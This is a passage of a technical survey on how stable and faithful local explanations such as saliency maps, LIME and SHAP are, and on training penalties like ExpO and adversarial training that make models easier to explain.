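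In a ReLU network, the Hessian is zero within each linear region, so the gradient changes only at the boundaries between regions, where it jumps. The earlier two-pixel network, whose score is 3 max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) + 4 max(0, x₂ − x₁), has such a boundary where x₁ = x₂. At (0.5, 0.49) the score is 1.53 and the gradient is (6, −3). At (0.5, 0.51) the score is 1.51 and the gradient is (2, 1). The score differs by only 0.02, but the effect of x₂ changes sign.

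Sarpong and Commey list a stability axiom under which an explanation may change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. This network's gradient breaks the axiom for any multiple, because two points on opposite sides of the boundary can be arbitrarily close together and still have different gradients. SmoothGrad at width 0.1 changes much less, from about (4.0, −1.1) to (3.8, −0.8).

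### Changing the map but not the prediction

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, showed how easily such changes occur in image networks. They took 512 photographs that the SqueezeNet network classified correctly and altered each pixel value slightly, without changing the predicted class. They tested gradient maps, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which traces differences from a reference input back through the network.

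Even random changes greatly altered which pixels ranked as most salient. When Ghorbani and colleagues raised or lowered every pixel value by 8 at random, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most salient pixels stayed in the top 1,000. The maps looked less different than this figure suggests, because many pixels have similar scores and small changes can reorder them. According to the paper's appendix, the random changes did not substantially alter the overall shape of the maps.

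Deliberate changes were far more damaging. The search algorithm took 300 small steps, each in the direction that most altered the map, and kept the image whose map had changed most among those that still had the original label. One variant lowered the scores of the top pixels, another moved the map's centre of mass, and a third concentrated the scores in a chosen region. In one example, the map for a correctly classified truck moved to a cloud above it. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate.

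Ghorbani and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the number of features. They analyse a model that applies a curved function q to a weighted sum, f(x) = q(w · x). If every feature moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, each gradient entry changes, relative to its size, by approximately

ε × (sum of the absolute weights) × q″/q′.

If the weight vector has length 1 and all d weights are equally large, the sum of their absolute values is √d, so many tiny changes can add up to a large one. Consistent with this, maps for the small CIFAR-10 images were harder to alter than maps for ImageNet photographs.

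However, this simple model can't explain why a map moves from a truck to a cloud. Its gradient is always a multiple of w, so every entry grows or shrinks by the same factor and the ranking of the pixels stays the same. Bob's probability is an example, since its gradient is always proportional to (2, −3). *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) uses the same kind of model to derive a limit on how much a gradient can change, so its derivation also covers changes in the gradient's length but not its direction.

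Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, dealt with direction. They altered photographs so that the map for one image came to resemble the map for another, such as a dog whose explanation looked like a cat's. Their algorithm minimised

‖h(x′) − target‖² + γ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²,

where h is the explanation, f here returns the outputs for all classes, and γ sets the importance of keeping those outputs constant. They tried six explanation methods on a VGG-16 network, with 100 images per method. The altered images looked almost the same as the originals, and their maps closely resembled the targets. Every image kept its class, and the median change in the outputs was around 0.001.

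They explain the instability geometrically. The inputs with the same output as x form a surface, and the gradient at x is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, a small move along it changes the gradient's direction a lot without changing the output. In ReLU networks, these surfaces have kinks, where the gradient's direction changes abruptly.

Dombrowski and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU with a smooth function called softplus, (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz)). A large β makes it almost identical to a ReLU, and a small β rounds off the kink. If n(x) is the gradient scaled to length 1, they prove that

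‖n(x) − n(x′)‖ ≤ βC × (distance from x to x′ along the surface),

where C depends on the network's weights, and the gradient must not vanish nearby. Halving β halves this limit.

The user switches to softplus only when computing the explanation, and the original network still makes the predictions. Softplus restored the original maps of manipulated images and made manipulation harder for an attacker who knew about the smoothing. It needs one forward and one backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 of each. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the two methods are nearly equivalent for a one-layer network. In the two-pixel network, softplus with β = 10 gives (4.1, −1.1) and (3.9, −0.9) on the two sides of the boundary, close to SmoothGrad's results.

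However, the smoothed map describes a modified network, and too much smoothing can make it wrong about the original network. With β = 1, a value that worked well for the image networks, the two-pixel network's gradients become (1.76, 0.12) and (1.71, 0.15). They are very stable, but the first gradient is positive for x₂, even though a small increase in x₂ at that point lowers the original network's score.

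### A limit for averaged gradients

Agarwal and colleagues proved in 2021 that SmoothGrad and C-LIME can change only at a limited rate. Suppose that the model has no jumps, that its gradient is never longer than G, and that the neighbourhood is Gaussian with width σ in every direction. Writing e for either explanation, the result has the form

‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ ≤ c (G/σ) ‖x − x′‖.

A model with a larger gradient can have less stable explanations, and a wider neighbourhood makes them more stable. The number of features does not appear in the limit on how much an explanation can change when the input changes slightly.

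The published theorem has c = 1/2, which is too small. The function |x| has a slope of −1 to the left of zero and 1 to the right, so G = 1, and at zero its average slope changes at a rate of 0.80/σ. With σ = 0.1, moving the input from −0.01 to 0.01 changes SmoothGrad's output by 0.16, but the published limit is 0.10.

The error is a factor of two in the proof. The difference between the two averages is at most G times the integral of |p − q|, where p and q are the Gaussian densities around x and x′. Agarwal and colleagues treat this integral as the total variation distance, but that distance is only half the integral. The correct constant is √(2/π), about 0.80, and the function |x| is an example where no smaller constant works. *Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Optimization* (2011) had already proved a version of the result with a constant of 1.

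The condition about jumps matters for C-LIME. For the earlier step function at σ = 0.1, C-LIME's slope falls from 4.0 at the step to 2.4 at a distance of 0.1, whereas taking G = 0 would imply that the slope never changes.

For photographs, the limit may guarantee nothing. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so changing each by 8 moves the image a distance of about 3,100. At a width of 50, the limit on the change in the explanation is then about 50G. But no average gradient is longer than G, so any two differ by at most 2G even without this limit.

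Agarwal and colleagues also measured stability on their three small networks. For each test input they generated ten neighbours by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every feature, and recorded the largest change in the explanation. The average of these largest changes approached zero as the number of samples grew. SmoothGrad levelled off at about 200 samples and remained more stable than C-LIME. Part of the instability at small sample sizes was sampling noise, which would have appeared even with an unchanged input.

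### Comparing gradients with LIME and SHAP

In 2018, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared the stability of gradient methods with that of LIME and SHAP. For each input, they searched within a distance of 0.1 for the neighbour whose explanation changed most relative to the change in input. They allowed 200 evaluations per search for the gradient methods and 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower.

On 100 handwritten digits, small changes to the input significantly affected the explanations from all the methods, and LIME's most of all. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concluded that methods which perturb the input are more prone to instability than gradient methods. But they found that gradient methods could also fail badly. A ResNet network gave two almost indistinguishable photographs of a bull mastiff probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, yet the saliency maps for the two were remarkably different.

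LIME did worst even though the search for its worst neighbour was less thorough, which strengthens the result. But the ratio can reflect random sampling as well as sensitivity to the input. If LIME draws new random samples for each input, its explanation changes even when the input does not, and dividing by a small distance magnifies that noise. For example, if two explanations differ by 0.01 through chance alone and the inputs are 0.001 apart, the ratio is 10.

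The methods also measure different things. The gradient of Bob's linear score is (2, −3) for everyone, so its ratio is zero. LIME with missing features set to zero returns (60, −60) for Bob and (62, −60) for someone who earns a thousand euros more, so its ratio is 2. Both results are correct, because LIME's coefficients are contributions here and a larger income contributes more.

A limit on a model's slope can also limit how fast contributions change. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) proves that if a model's output changes by at most L per unit of Euclidean distance, its exact SHAP values change by at most 2√d × L per unit, because SHAP values are averages of differences between outputs. A limit on the slope does not limit how fast the gradient changes. For example, the slope of the rippled function never exceeds 6 but can change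 at a rate of 250 per unit.

### Why LIME varies between runs

*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) isolates the variation between runs by changing only the random copies and keeping the image, model, superpixels and settings fixed, then averages the rank correlation between every pair of runs. Fixing the random seed would make LIME return the same answer each time, but it would only hide the variation, because another seed would give another answer.

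*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) traces much of the variation to LIME's weights. LIME weights each copy by its distance from the original, measured as the number of missing superpixels. At σ = 0.25, each missing superpixel multiplies the weight by e⁻¹⁶, or about 10⁻⁷. In an image with 20 superpixels, a typical copy lacks ten of them and has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Only one copy in 50,000 lacks fewer than two. Because almost all the copies have negligible weight, the ridge penalty dominates the fit and pushes the coefficients towards zero.

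To measure the effect, they explained 100 ImageNet photographs with ten random seeds each and compared the top 20 superpixels from different runs. The average Jaccard index, the number of shared superpixels divided by the number that appear in either list, was about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 copies. Removing the weights made LIME more stable.

Their remedy is to draw nearby copies in the first place instead of drawing distant ones and then discounting them. A version called GLIME-Binomial keeps each superpixel with probability

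1 / (1 + e^(−1/σ²))

and gives every copy the same weight. With unlimited copies it returns the same explanation as LIME. At σ = 1 it keeps 73% of the superpixels, so a copy of the 20-superpixel image lacks about five and counts fully. A typical LIME copy lacks ten and has a weight of 0.00005.

Tan and colleagues report that GLIME-Binomial was stable with only 200 to 400 copies at σ = 0.25. But by their formula, it removes a superpixel at that width only about once in nine million draws. With 400 copies of the 20-superpixel image, there is a 99.9% chance that every copy is identical to the original. With no variation to fit, the surrogate would give each superpixel the same coefficient on every run. Their theorem on sample sizes points to the same problem, because the number of copies it guarantees to be enough contains the factor e^(4/σ²), about 6 × 10²⁷ at this width. GLIME-Gauss, which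 is essentially C-LIME with a ridge penalty, avoids this problem by adding Gaussian noise to the features.

The weights also depend on the distance measure. The LIME package uses cosine distance for images by default, which gives a copy with half its superpixels a weight of about 0.5 at σ = 0.25, rather than 10⁻⁷⁰. This may be why LIME looks more stable in some other measurements. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) ran LIME ten times on each of 100 images with fixed superpixels and compared the rankings of the ten most important superpixels. LIME scored 0.889 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), and two variants that fill the gaps with realistic content scored 0.852 and 0.723.

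Stability between runs also depends on the model and the input. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) used LIME to explain predictions about recorded sequences of events. The datasets on which LIME was most stable often differed between one type of classifier and another (a rank correlation of 0.43). LIME was also less stable on longer sequences, strongly for a neural network (a correlation of −0.66) but only slightly for boosted trees (−0.16).

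*Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) likewise found that LIME's stability score varied among four types of tree ensemble. On data about staff leaving a company, the score was 0.745 for random forests and 0.524 for LightGBM, a kind of gradient boosting. On a telecoms dataset, however, all four types scored between 0.80 and 0.83. LIME's stability on one model is therefore weak evidence of its stability on another.

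Using real data instead of random copies removes the variation between runs. *ITL-LIME* (2025) takes real examples from a related dataset and from the neighbourhood of the input. In one test it selected the same features on every run, whereas standard LIME's selections had an average overlap of 0.79. DLIME, an older method that also uses real examples, was equally consistent. But perfect agreement between runs shows only that the procedure involves no chance, and Tan and colleagues warn that DLIME's explanations may not be good local approximations.

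For methods that do sample, a useful alternative is to measure and report the variation. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) runs each explainer 50 times on each input, estimates the distribution of every feature's score, and checks whether the distributions differ enough to support the ranking. If the scores for income and debt overlap almost completely, the results don't establish which feature matters more, even if income comes first on average.

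LIME's explanations depend on its settings, and drawing more samples does not remove this dependence. *s-LIME* reports that changing LIME's width from 0.75 to 100 reordered the features on the wine dataset. Tan and colleagues show that the explanation also changes with the reference value that fills in missing parts. These changes aren't necessarily errors, but presenting an explanation without its settings is misleading.

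### What a stability score is worth

A useless explainer can get a perfect stability score, as the earlier one that returned (0, 0) for every applicant does. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) adds that a poor score may only reflect variation in the model's decision boundary near x. In the two-pixel network, the gradients (6, −3) and (2, 1) are both correct, each on its own side of the boundary. An explainer that returned (6, −3) on both sides would be more stable but wrong on one side.

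Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that, in their own experiments, the saliency map correctly captures the network's sensitivity at both the original and the changed input, and that the network itself is fragile. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves a stronger result, that where a model's output jumps, no explanation that follows the model's local behaviour can also be stable.

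A less stable explainer can be more accurate. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) tested LIME, SHAP and a third method on logistic regression and naive Bayes, two simple models for which the correct explanation is known. LIME's explanations were the least stable and also the closest to the correct ones.

The randomisation test for saliency maps can detect an explainer that always returns the same map. Sriram and Conati (2023), in *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods*, randomise one layer at a time and treat two maps as the same if a standard measure of image similarity reaches 0.99. Random noise passes this test but fails a stability test, so requiring both tests would exclude constant maps and noise. An explainer that drew one random map for each model and returned it for every input would still pass both, and only a test of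 fidelity would exclude it.

Instability can still be evidence against an explanation when the explanation changes more than the model does. Yeh and colleagues prove a general version of the following argument. Suppose an explanation predicts that removing a patch will lower the output by 5 at one input and by 8 at a nearby one, but the true effects differ by only 0.1. The two prediction errors must then differ by at least 2.9, so at least one of them is 1.45 or more in size. The jump in LIME's income coefficient from −24 to 8 is similar evidence against reading it as a slope, because the slope of the lender's formula does not change.

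A stability test has to compare the change in an explanation with the change in the effects it describes, not just with the change in the output. Bhusal and colleagues distinguish input-side stability, which is how little a map changes when noise alters the image, from output-side stability, which compares the map's change with the change in the model's outputs. Adversarial training can improve input-side stability and worsen output-side stability. But a correct gradient can also score badly on output-side stability. At the boundary in the two-pixel network, for example, the output changes by only 0.02 while the true slopes change greatly.

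How stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola consider a classifier that relies partly on background noise, and on different parts of it in different images. Someone debugging the classifier needs an explanation that includes the noise, even though it varies from image to image, while someone studying the objects in the photographs would do better with an explanation restricted to features that the model uses consistently. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) similarly argues that the right balance between faithfulness and stability depends on the task.

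If Bob and a near-identical applicant receive conflicting explanations, the lender can find out why by changing the same feature in both applications and running the model again. If the scores change in the same way, at least one explanation is wrong about that change. If they change differently, the model treats the two applicants differently, and a smoother explanation would hide this from the applicants.

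## Training models whose local explanations hold

When a local explanation is inaccurate or unstable, the cause is often the model rather than the explainer. Smoothing the explanation afterwards only partly helps because, as Mehrpanah and colleagues point out, the smoothed explanation describes a smoother substitute for the model. Some researchers instead train the model so that a simple local explanation describes it well.

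Training normally adjusts a model to minimise its prediction error. These methods minimise

prediction error + γ × penalty,

where γ sets the weight of the penalty. They differ mainly in what they penalise.

### Penalties on the gradient

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalise the gradient on features that an expert has ruled out. The expert marks the features that should be irrelevant to each training example. The penalty for that example is

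sum over marked features j of (∂/∂xⱼ Σₖ log Pₖ)²,

where Pₖ is the model's probability for class k. If an expert ruled out debt for Bob's lender, the derivative for Bob would be −3 × (1 − 2 × 0.27), or about −1.4, and he would add about 1.9 to the penalty. Training could reduce this by giving debt less weight. Ross and colleagues chose not to reward large gradients on relevant features, because these can rightly be small for inputs far from the decision boundary.

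One test of the method used handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. In the training images, each digit had its own shade of square, but in the test images the shade was random. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images and only 55% on the test images. Penalising the gradient inside the squares raised test accuracy to about 96%, the level the same network reached on normal digits. This is better evidence than a cleaner saliency map, because it shows that the network had stopped relying on the squares.

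The method requires someone who knows which features to rule out. It also doesn't make the model's response to the remaining features easier to describe.

A self-explaining neural network, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola introduced in 2018, produces an explanation along with each prediction. In the simplest version, it computes a list of coefficients θ(x) for each input, and its output is

f(x) = θ(x) · x.

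Although these coefficients look like the weights of a linear model, they may not show how each input affects the output. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a target x₁ + 3x₂ at the input (2, 4). The correct weights are (1, 3), but (7, 0) also gives the correct output of 14. A network could therefore predict perfectly while assigning x₂ a coefficient of zero.

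Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola prevent this by penalising the distance between θ(x) and the input gradient. In the example, the gradient is (1, 3) whichever coefficients the network produces, so the distance is 0 for the correct coefficients and about 6.7 for (7, 0).

Tying the coefficients to the gradient does not guarantee that either is stable. The output of the earlier two-pixel network always equals its gradient times its input. If that network used its gradient as its coefficients, the penalty would be zero on both sides of the boundary, but the coefficients would still jump from (6, −3) to (2, 1). In Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's experiments, however, self-explaining networks were consistently more stable than LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods they tested.

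The penalty reduced accuracy on handwritten digits only slightly, from 99.1% without it to 98.7% at the strongest setting. The 2019 paper by Plumb and colleagues gives a lower figure, roughly 97%. The coefficients can also apply to features that the network learns, such as the diagonal strokes common in sevens. Researchers have since developed many other designs, which *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) groups by whether they explain through attributions, functions, concepts, prototypes or rules.

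### ExpO's fidelity penalty

Penalties on the gradient have no width to choose, so they cannot target changes of a particular size. ExpO, short for Explanation-based Optimization, is the method that Plumb and colleagues propose. It penalises the error of a line fitted over a neighbourhood, and requires neither an expert nor a special type of network. For each training example x, the algorithm does the following:

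1. Draw m points from a Gaussian centred on x.
2. Run the model on each point.
3. Fit a linear function to the outputs by least squares.
4. Use the mean squared error of that function as the penalty.

Every step has a derivative, so back-propagation can calculate how each of the model's weights affects the penalty. Using LIME or MAPLE in step 3 would be slower, and MAPLE's forest has no useful derivative.

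For the rippled function x + 0.1 sin(50x), the penalty at width 0.5 is 0.005, all of it due to the ripple. Halving the ripple's height would reduce the penalty to a quarter, while the overall slope of 1 adds nothing. (The published algorithm leaves out the line's constant, but the examples here include it.)

This distinguishes ExpO from methods that limit how steep a model can be. A model's Lipschitz constant is the most its output can change per unit change in input. The function 100x has a Lipschitz constant of 100, but a line fits it perfectly, so its ExpO penalty is zero. The function 0.1 sin(50x) has a constant of only 5, yet its penalty at width 0.5 is 0.005, because the best line is almost flat and misses the ripple. Limiting steepness would flatten 100x, although it is the easier function to explain. Plumb and colleagues compare their penalty to limiting the Lipschitz constant of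 whatever the explanation leaves unexplained. They also found that standard penalties on the size of a network's weights did not significantly affect explanation quality.

The main drawback is that ExpO fits a linear model for every example at every training step, and the computation for each fit grows at least with the cube of the number of features. A conference reviewer of the paper by Plumb and colleagues objected that this makes ExpO unusable for high-dimensional inputs, where people most want explanations.

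A faster version, ExpO-1D-Fidelity, picks one feature at random, varies only that feature and penalises the error of a line fitted along it. The computation needed for the fit therefore does not depend on the number of features. On a dataset with 90 features, each training step took about half as long. However, this version cannot detect interactions. The function x₁x₂ is linear in each feature when the other is fixed, so its one-dimensional penalty is always zero, while its full penalty at width 0.5 is 0.0625.

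### Experiments on tables of data

In 2020, Plumb and colleagues tested ExpO on seven regression datasets and one dataset for predicting deaths in hospital. For each dataset, they chose the neural network that predicted best on validation data, then trained the same architecture again with the penalty, which used a width of 0.5. They then explained predictions on test data with LIME and MAPLE, and measured fidelity and stability over a Gaussian of width 0.1.

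The table shows average errors over 20 trials, without and with the full penalty, on six of the seven regression datasets. The seventh, Day, is nearly linear, so all its errors were tiny.

| Dataset | Features | Model's prediction error | LIME's neighbourhood error | MAPLE's neighbourhood error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto MPG | 7 | 0.14 → 0.13 | 0.041 → 0.011 | 0.018 → 0.0015 |
| Communities | 102 | 0.49 → 0.46 | 0.110 → 0.079 | 0.31 → 0.24 |
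| Housing | 11 | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.140 → 0.057 | 0.066 → 0.033 |
| Music | 69 | 0.72 → 0.67 | 0.112 → 0.066 | 0.18 → 0.14 |
| Red wine | 11 | 0.65 → 0.64 | 0.033 → 0.0025 | 0.013 → 0.0028 |
| MSD (songs) | 90 | 0.583 → 0.557 | 0.117 → 0.029 | not measured |

Plumb and colleagues put the gain in fidelity at 25% or more, and many of the gains exceeded 50%. A few average gains were slightly smaller. For example, the error of MAPLE's explanations on Music fell by 22%. They report lower prediction error on Communities, Day and MSD, and similar error on the other datasets. The one-dimensional version generally improved the explanations less and had no significant effect on accuracy overall.

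The hospital dataset covered 9,104 patients. Accuracy was 83.0% without a penalty, 83.4% with the full penalty and 82.0% with the one-dimensional penalty. With the full penalty, LIME's error in explaining one of the two logits fell from 0.182 to 0.051, and MAPLE's fell from 0.035 to 0.018. Some of this improvement could come from smaller logits, since halving every logit would leave each predicted class unchanged but reduce the squared error of an explanation to a quarter. Regression is less prone to this problem because the model has to match targets on a fixed scale.

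Plumb and colleagues also compared ExpO with a self-explaining network on a breast-cancer dataset. When they increased the penalty until ExpO was only about as accurate as the self-explaining network, LIME and MAPLE explained the ExpO model better than they explained the self-explaining network. One reviewer of the paper objected that nobody should use LIME on a network that explains itself. The self-explaining network's own coefficients had a neighbourhood error of 0.00003, compared with 0.0035 for LIME on the ExpO model, but their stability score was worse, at 0.0021 compared with LIME's 0.000024. Each method was far better on one measure, though Plumb and colleagues call the results generally comparable.

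Reviewers also criticised the experiments for scoring ExpO on the measures it optimises, but the improvements extended to test data and to MAPLE, whose neighbourhoods the penalty does not use. The 2019 version also includes a theorem that good fidelity on training examples carries over to new ones. Its proof relies on an inequality that holds only if the model does not depend on those training examples. A trained model does depend on them, so the measurements on test data are better evidence than the theorem.

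### Whether people could use the explanations

A user study provides more independent evidence. Plumb and colleagues recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed them two models of house prices side by side, one trained normally and one with ExpO. Participants started from the same house for both models and had to bring each model's predicted price into a target range. They could change one feature at a time by a fixed amount, and saw a new explanation after every change. The interface hid the feature names, so participants could not rely on what they knew about houses.

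The researchers excluded six participants whose long sequences of steps suggested random clicking, which left 54. These participants needed an average of 8.00 steps with the ExpO model and 11.45 with the other model. Twenty-eight found the ExpO model's explanations more useful, 11 preferred the other model's, and 15 had no preference. A simple program that chose its changes from the explanations alone also did better with the ExpO model.

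The task closely resembles Bob's problem of finding out how to change a model's output, and it tests whether the explanations' predictions come true. It does not compare ExpO with other ways of training explainable models. Some participants preferred the normally trained model because its explanations predicted larger changes. Plumb and colleagues suggest that these participants benefited when the price jumped unexpectedly into the target range.

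### Combining coefficients with a neighbourhood penalty

Hammer and colleagues apply a similar penalty to networks that produce their own coefficients. Their method uses each example's coefficients to predict the model's output at nearby points, and penalises the error. These points lie between the example and real neighbours with the same label or a similar target value. The researchers considered matching the coefficients to the gradient, but rejected this because gradients can reflect tiny fluctuations and because that penalty requires second derivatives, which take a lot of computation.

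In one test, the true function was 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, and the true slopes at the chosen input were 0.67 and 0.90. Without the penalty, the network's coefficients were −0.005 and 0.009, so neither feature appeared to matter. With the penalty, they were 0.66 and 0.91. The two networks had almost equal mean squared errors, 0.0115 and 0.0118, so comparing their accuracy would not have exposed the bad explanation.

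On seven real datasets, the penalty raised the average AUROC from 0.808 to 0.818. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. CatBoost, a tree-based method, scored 0.829. The penalty lowered the score on two datasets. On one of these, which has 1,636 features, the score fell from 0.787 to 0.752.

For classification, drawing neighbours with the same label means the penalty does not check the explanation along the path from a refused applicant to an approved one, which is the change someone like Bob wants to make.

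### Stable saliency maps on handwritten digits

For images, Plumb and colleagues use a different penalty, ExpO-Stability, which is the average of (f(x′) − f(x))² over nearby inputs x′. They trained one network normally and one with this penalty on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Neighbouring inputs differed by up to 0.05 in each pixel. Both networks were 99% accurate, but the average distance between the saliency maps of neighbouring inputs fell from 6.94 to 0.0008 with the penalty.

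Some of this fall may reflect smaller gradients rather than more consistent maps, because the penalty applies to any change in the output, even one that a line would predict perfectly. For Bob's linear score and the four neighbours one thousand euros away, the penalty is 6.5, although the gradient is the same everywhere. Training could reduce it to 1.6 by halving both weights, which would make the model less responsive but its explanation no more stable. In effect, the penalty favours models for which an explanation of all zeros is accurate.

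The stability measure isn't corrected for scale either. If every gradient became k times smaller, the squared distance between maps would fall by a factor of k². The 2020 version of the paper defines stability as a squared distance, and by that definition gradients 93 times smaller would account for the whole fall. The 2019 version describes these figures as unsquared distances, so the gradients would have to be about 8,700 times smaller.

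The penalty probably does more than shrink the saliency maps. A displayed map usually doesn't show its overall scale, so maps that had only shrunk would look the same as before. The published maps look different, and those trained with the penalty focus on the presence or absence of particular pen strokes. The figures do not separate this change in pattern from the change in size, but scaling every map to the same length before comparing them would.

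### Adversarial training and feature-map smoothing

Adversarial training also limits how much a model's output can change nearby. At each step, an algorithm looks for the small change to an image that most increases the model's error, then trains the model on the altered image. If each pixel can change by at most ε and the model is nearly linear over that range, the largest possible change in the output is

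ε × (sum of the absolute gradient entries).

Training a model to resist such changes therefore tends to shrink this sum. It also favours gradients concentrated on a few pixels. For example, the gradients (5, 0) and (3, 4) have the same length, but their sums are 5 and 7.

*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for two-layer ReLU networks and a method closely related to adversarial training. As the data and the network grow and ε shrinks, training selects, from the most accurate classifiers, one that minimises the average of this sum plus a measure of complexity. The paper's experiments confirm that adversarial training reduces the sum. Adversarial training therefore produces cleaner maps partly by making gradients smaller, so an unscaled stability score would overstate its benefit.

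A March 2026 study by Bhusal and colleagues combines adversarial training with feature-map smoothing. An image network's early layers produce feature maps, which are grids showing where a learned pattern appears. The researchers insert a block that blurs and mixes these grids, then adds the result to the originals. Unlike SmoothGrad, the block is part of the network and affects its predictions.

They compared a normally trained network, an adversarially trained one, and one that combined adversarial training with smoothing. Each cell below gives the results in that order. Sparsity and instability were measured on plain gradient maps. Higher sparsity means a map concentrates on fewer pixels, and lower output-side instability means the map changes less relative to the model's outputs.

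| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | Sparsity | Output-side instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.9 / 79.9 / 80.3 | 0.54 / 0.74 / 0.73 | 11.03 / 13.12 / 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9 / 80.5 / 80.8 | 0.49 / 0.68 / 0.67 | 2.33 / 2.55 / 2.54 |
| Imagenette | 96.3 / 70.8 / 66.6 | 0.51 / 0.53 / 0.54 | 2.74 / 2.88 / 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser and more resistant to noise in the image, and smoothing made them more resistant still. Adversarial training also reduced output-side stability. Smoothing restored some of it, but the normally trained network was still the most stable in this sense on all three datasets. In a deletion test of fidelity, gradient maps from the smoothed network scored slightly higher than those from the normal network on Fashion-MNIST and clearly higher on the other two datasets.

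On Imagenette, the smoothed network made about nine times as many errors as the normal one. The explanation scores do not reflect this, because Bhusal and colleagues calculated them only on images that all three networks classified correctly.

They also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate maps for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 images on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating for whether a map gave sufficient information was 2.08 for the normal network, 2.99 with adversarial training, and 3.33 with both adversarial training and smoothing. The ratings for trust in the classification were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14, in the same order. In a direct comparison, 58% found the smoothed network's maps the easiest to understand. The study is good evidence that people prefer these maps, but it also suggests that clear maps can make people trust a less accurate model, since the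 smoothed network was about ten percentage points less accurate than the normal one.

A penalty can also improve how a heatmap looks without making it more faithful. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a network to classify brain tumours from 3,064 MRI images. Their penalty favoured Grad-CAM heatmaps that stayed consistent when the image was flipped or cropped. The share of each heatmap that fell inside the tumour rose from 11% to 18% on average, and accuracy rose slightly. But scores improved on only one of three fidelity tests, worsening on another and staying the same on the third. Earlier work had shown that parts of these images outside the tumour can reveal its type, so a heatmap that focuses on the tumour may leave out evidence the network uses. Akter and colleagues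 recommend measuring consistency, location and fidelity separately.

### Changing the model being explained

Retraining a model cannot explain a decision it has already made. If Bob's lender refused him with its old model, an explanation of a new, smoother model may give the wrong reasons for that refusal. In the housing experiment, Plumb and colleagues found that the ExpO model was about as accurate as the normal model but generally relied more on the share of lower-status residents and less on distance to employment centres.

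This objection has less force before the lender starts using a model, because there are no past decisions to explain. The data may also allow several accurate models. Ross and colleagues created small images that a network could classify using either the corner pixels or three pixels in the top row. Ordinary training consistently produced the corner rule, but penalising gradients in the corners made the network learn the top-row rule. If two models are equally accurate, the lender can reasonably choose the one that is easier to explain, provided that it also makes the decisions.

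ExpO's regression results suggest that such a choice is often available for tables of data. For images, the Imagenette results show that it can reduce accuracy, and that loss may matter more than a clearer map. A model with good average accuracy can also be inaccurate near a real threshold. If applicants who earn less than 32 thousand euros do repay much less often, a model smooth enough for a single line to describe it would misjudge people on both sides of that threshold. The lender would need to check accuracy there separately, and reduce γ if the penalty had smoothed away a real jump.
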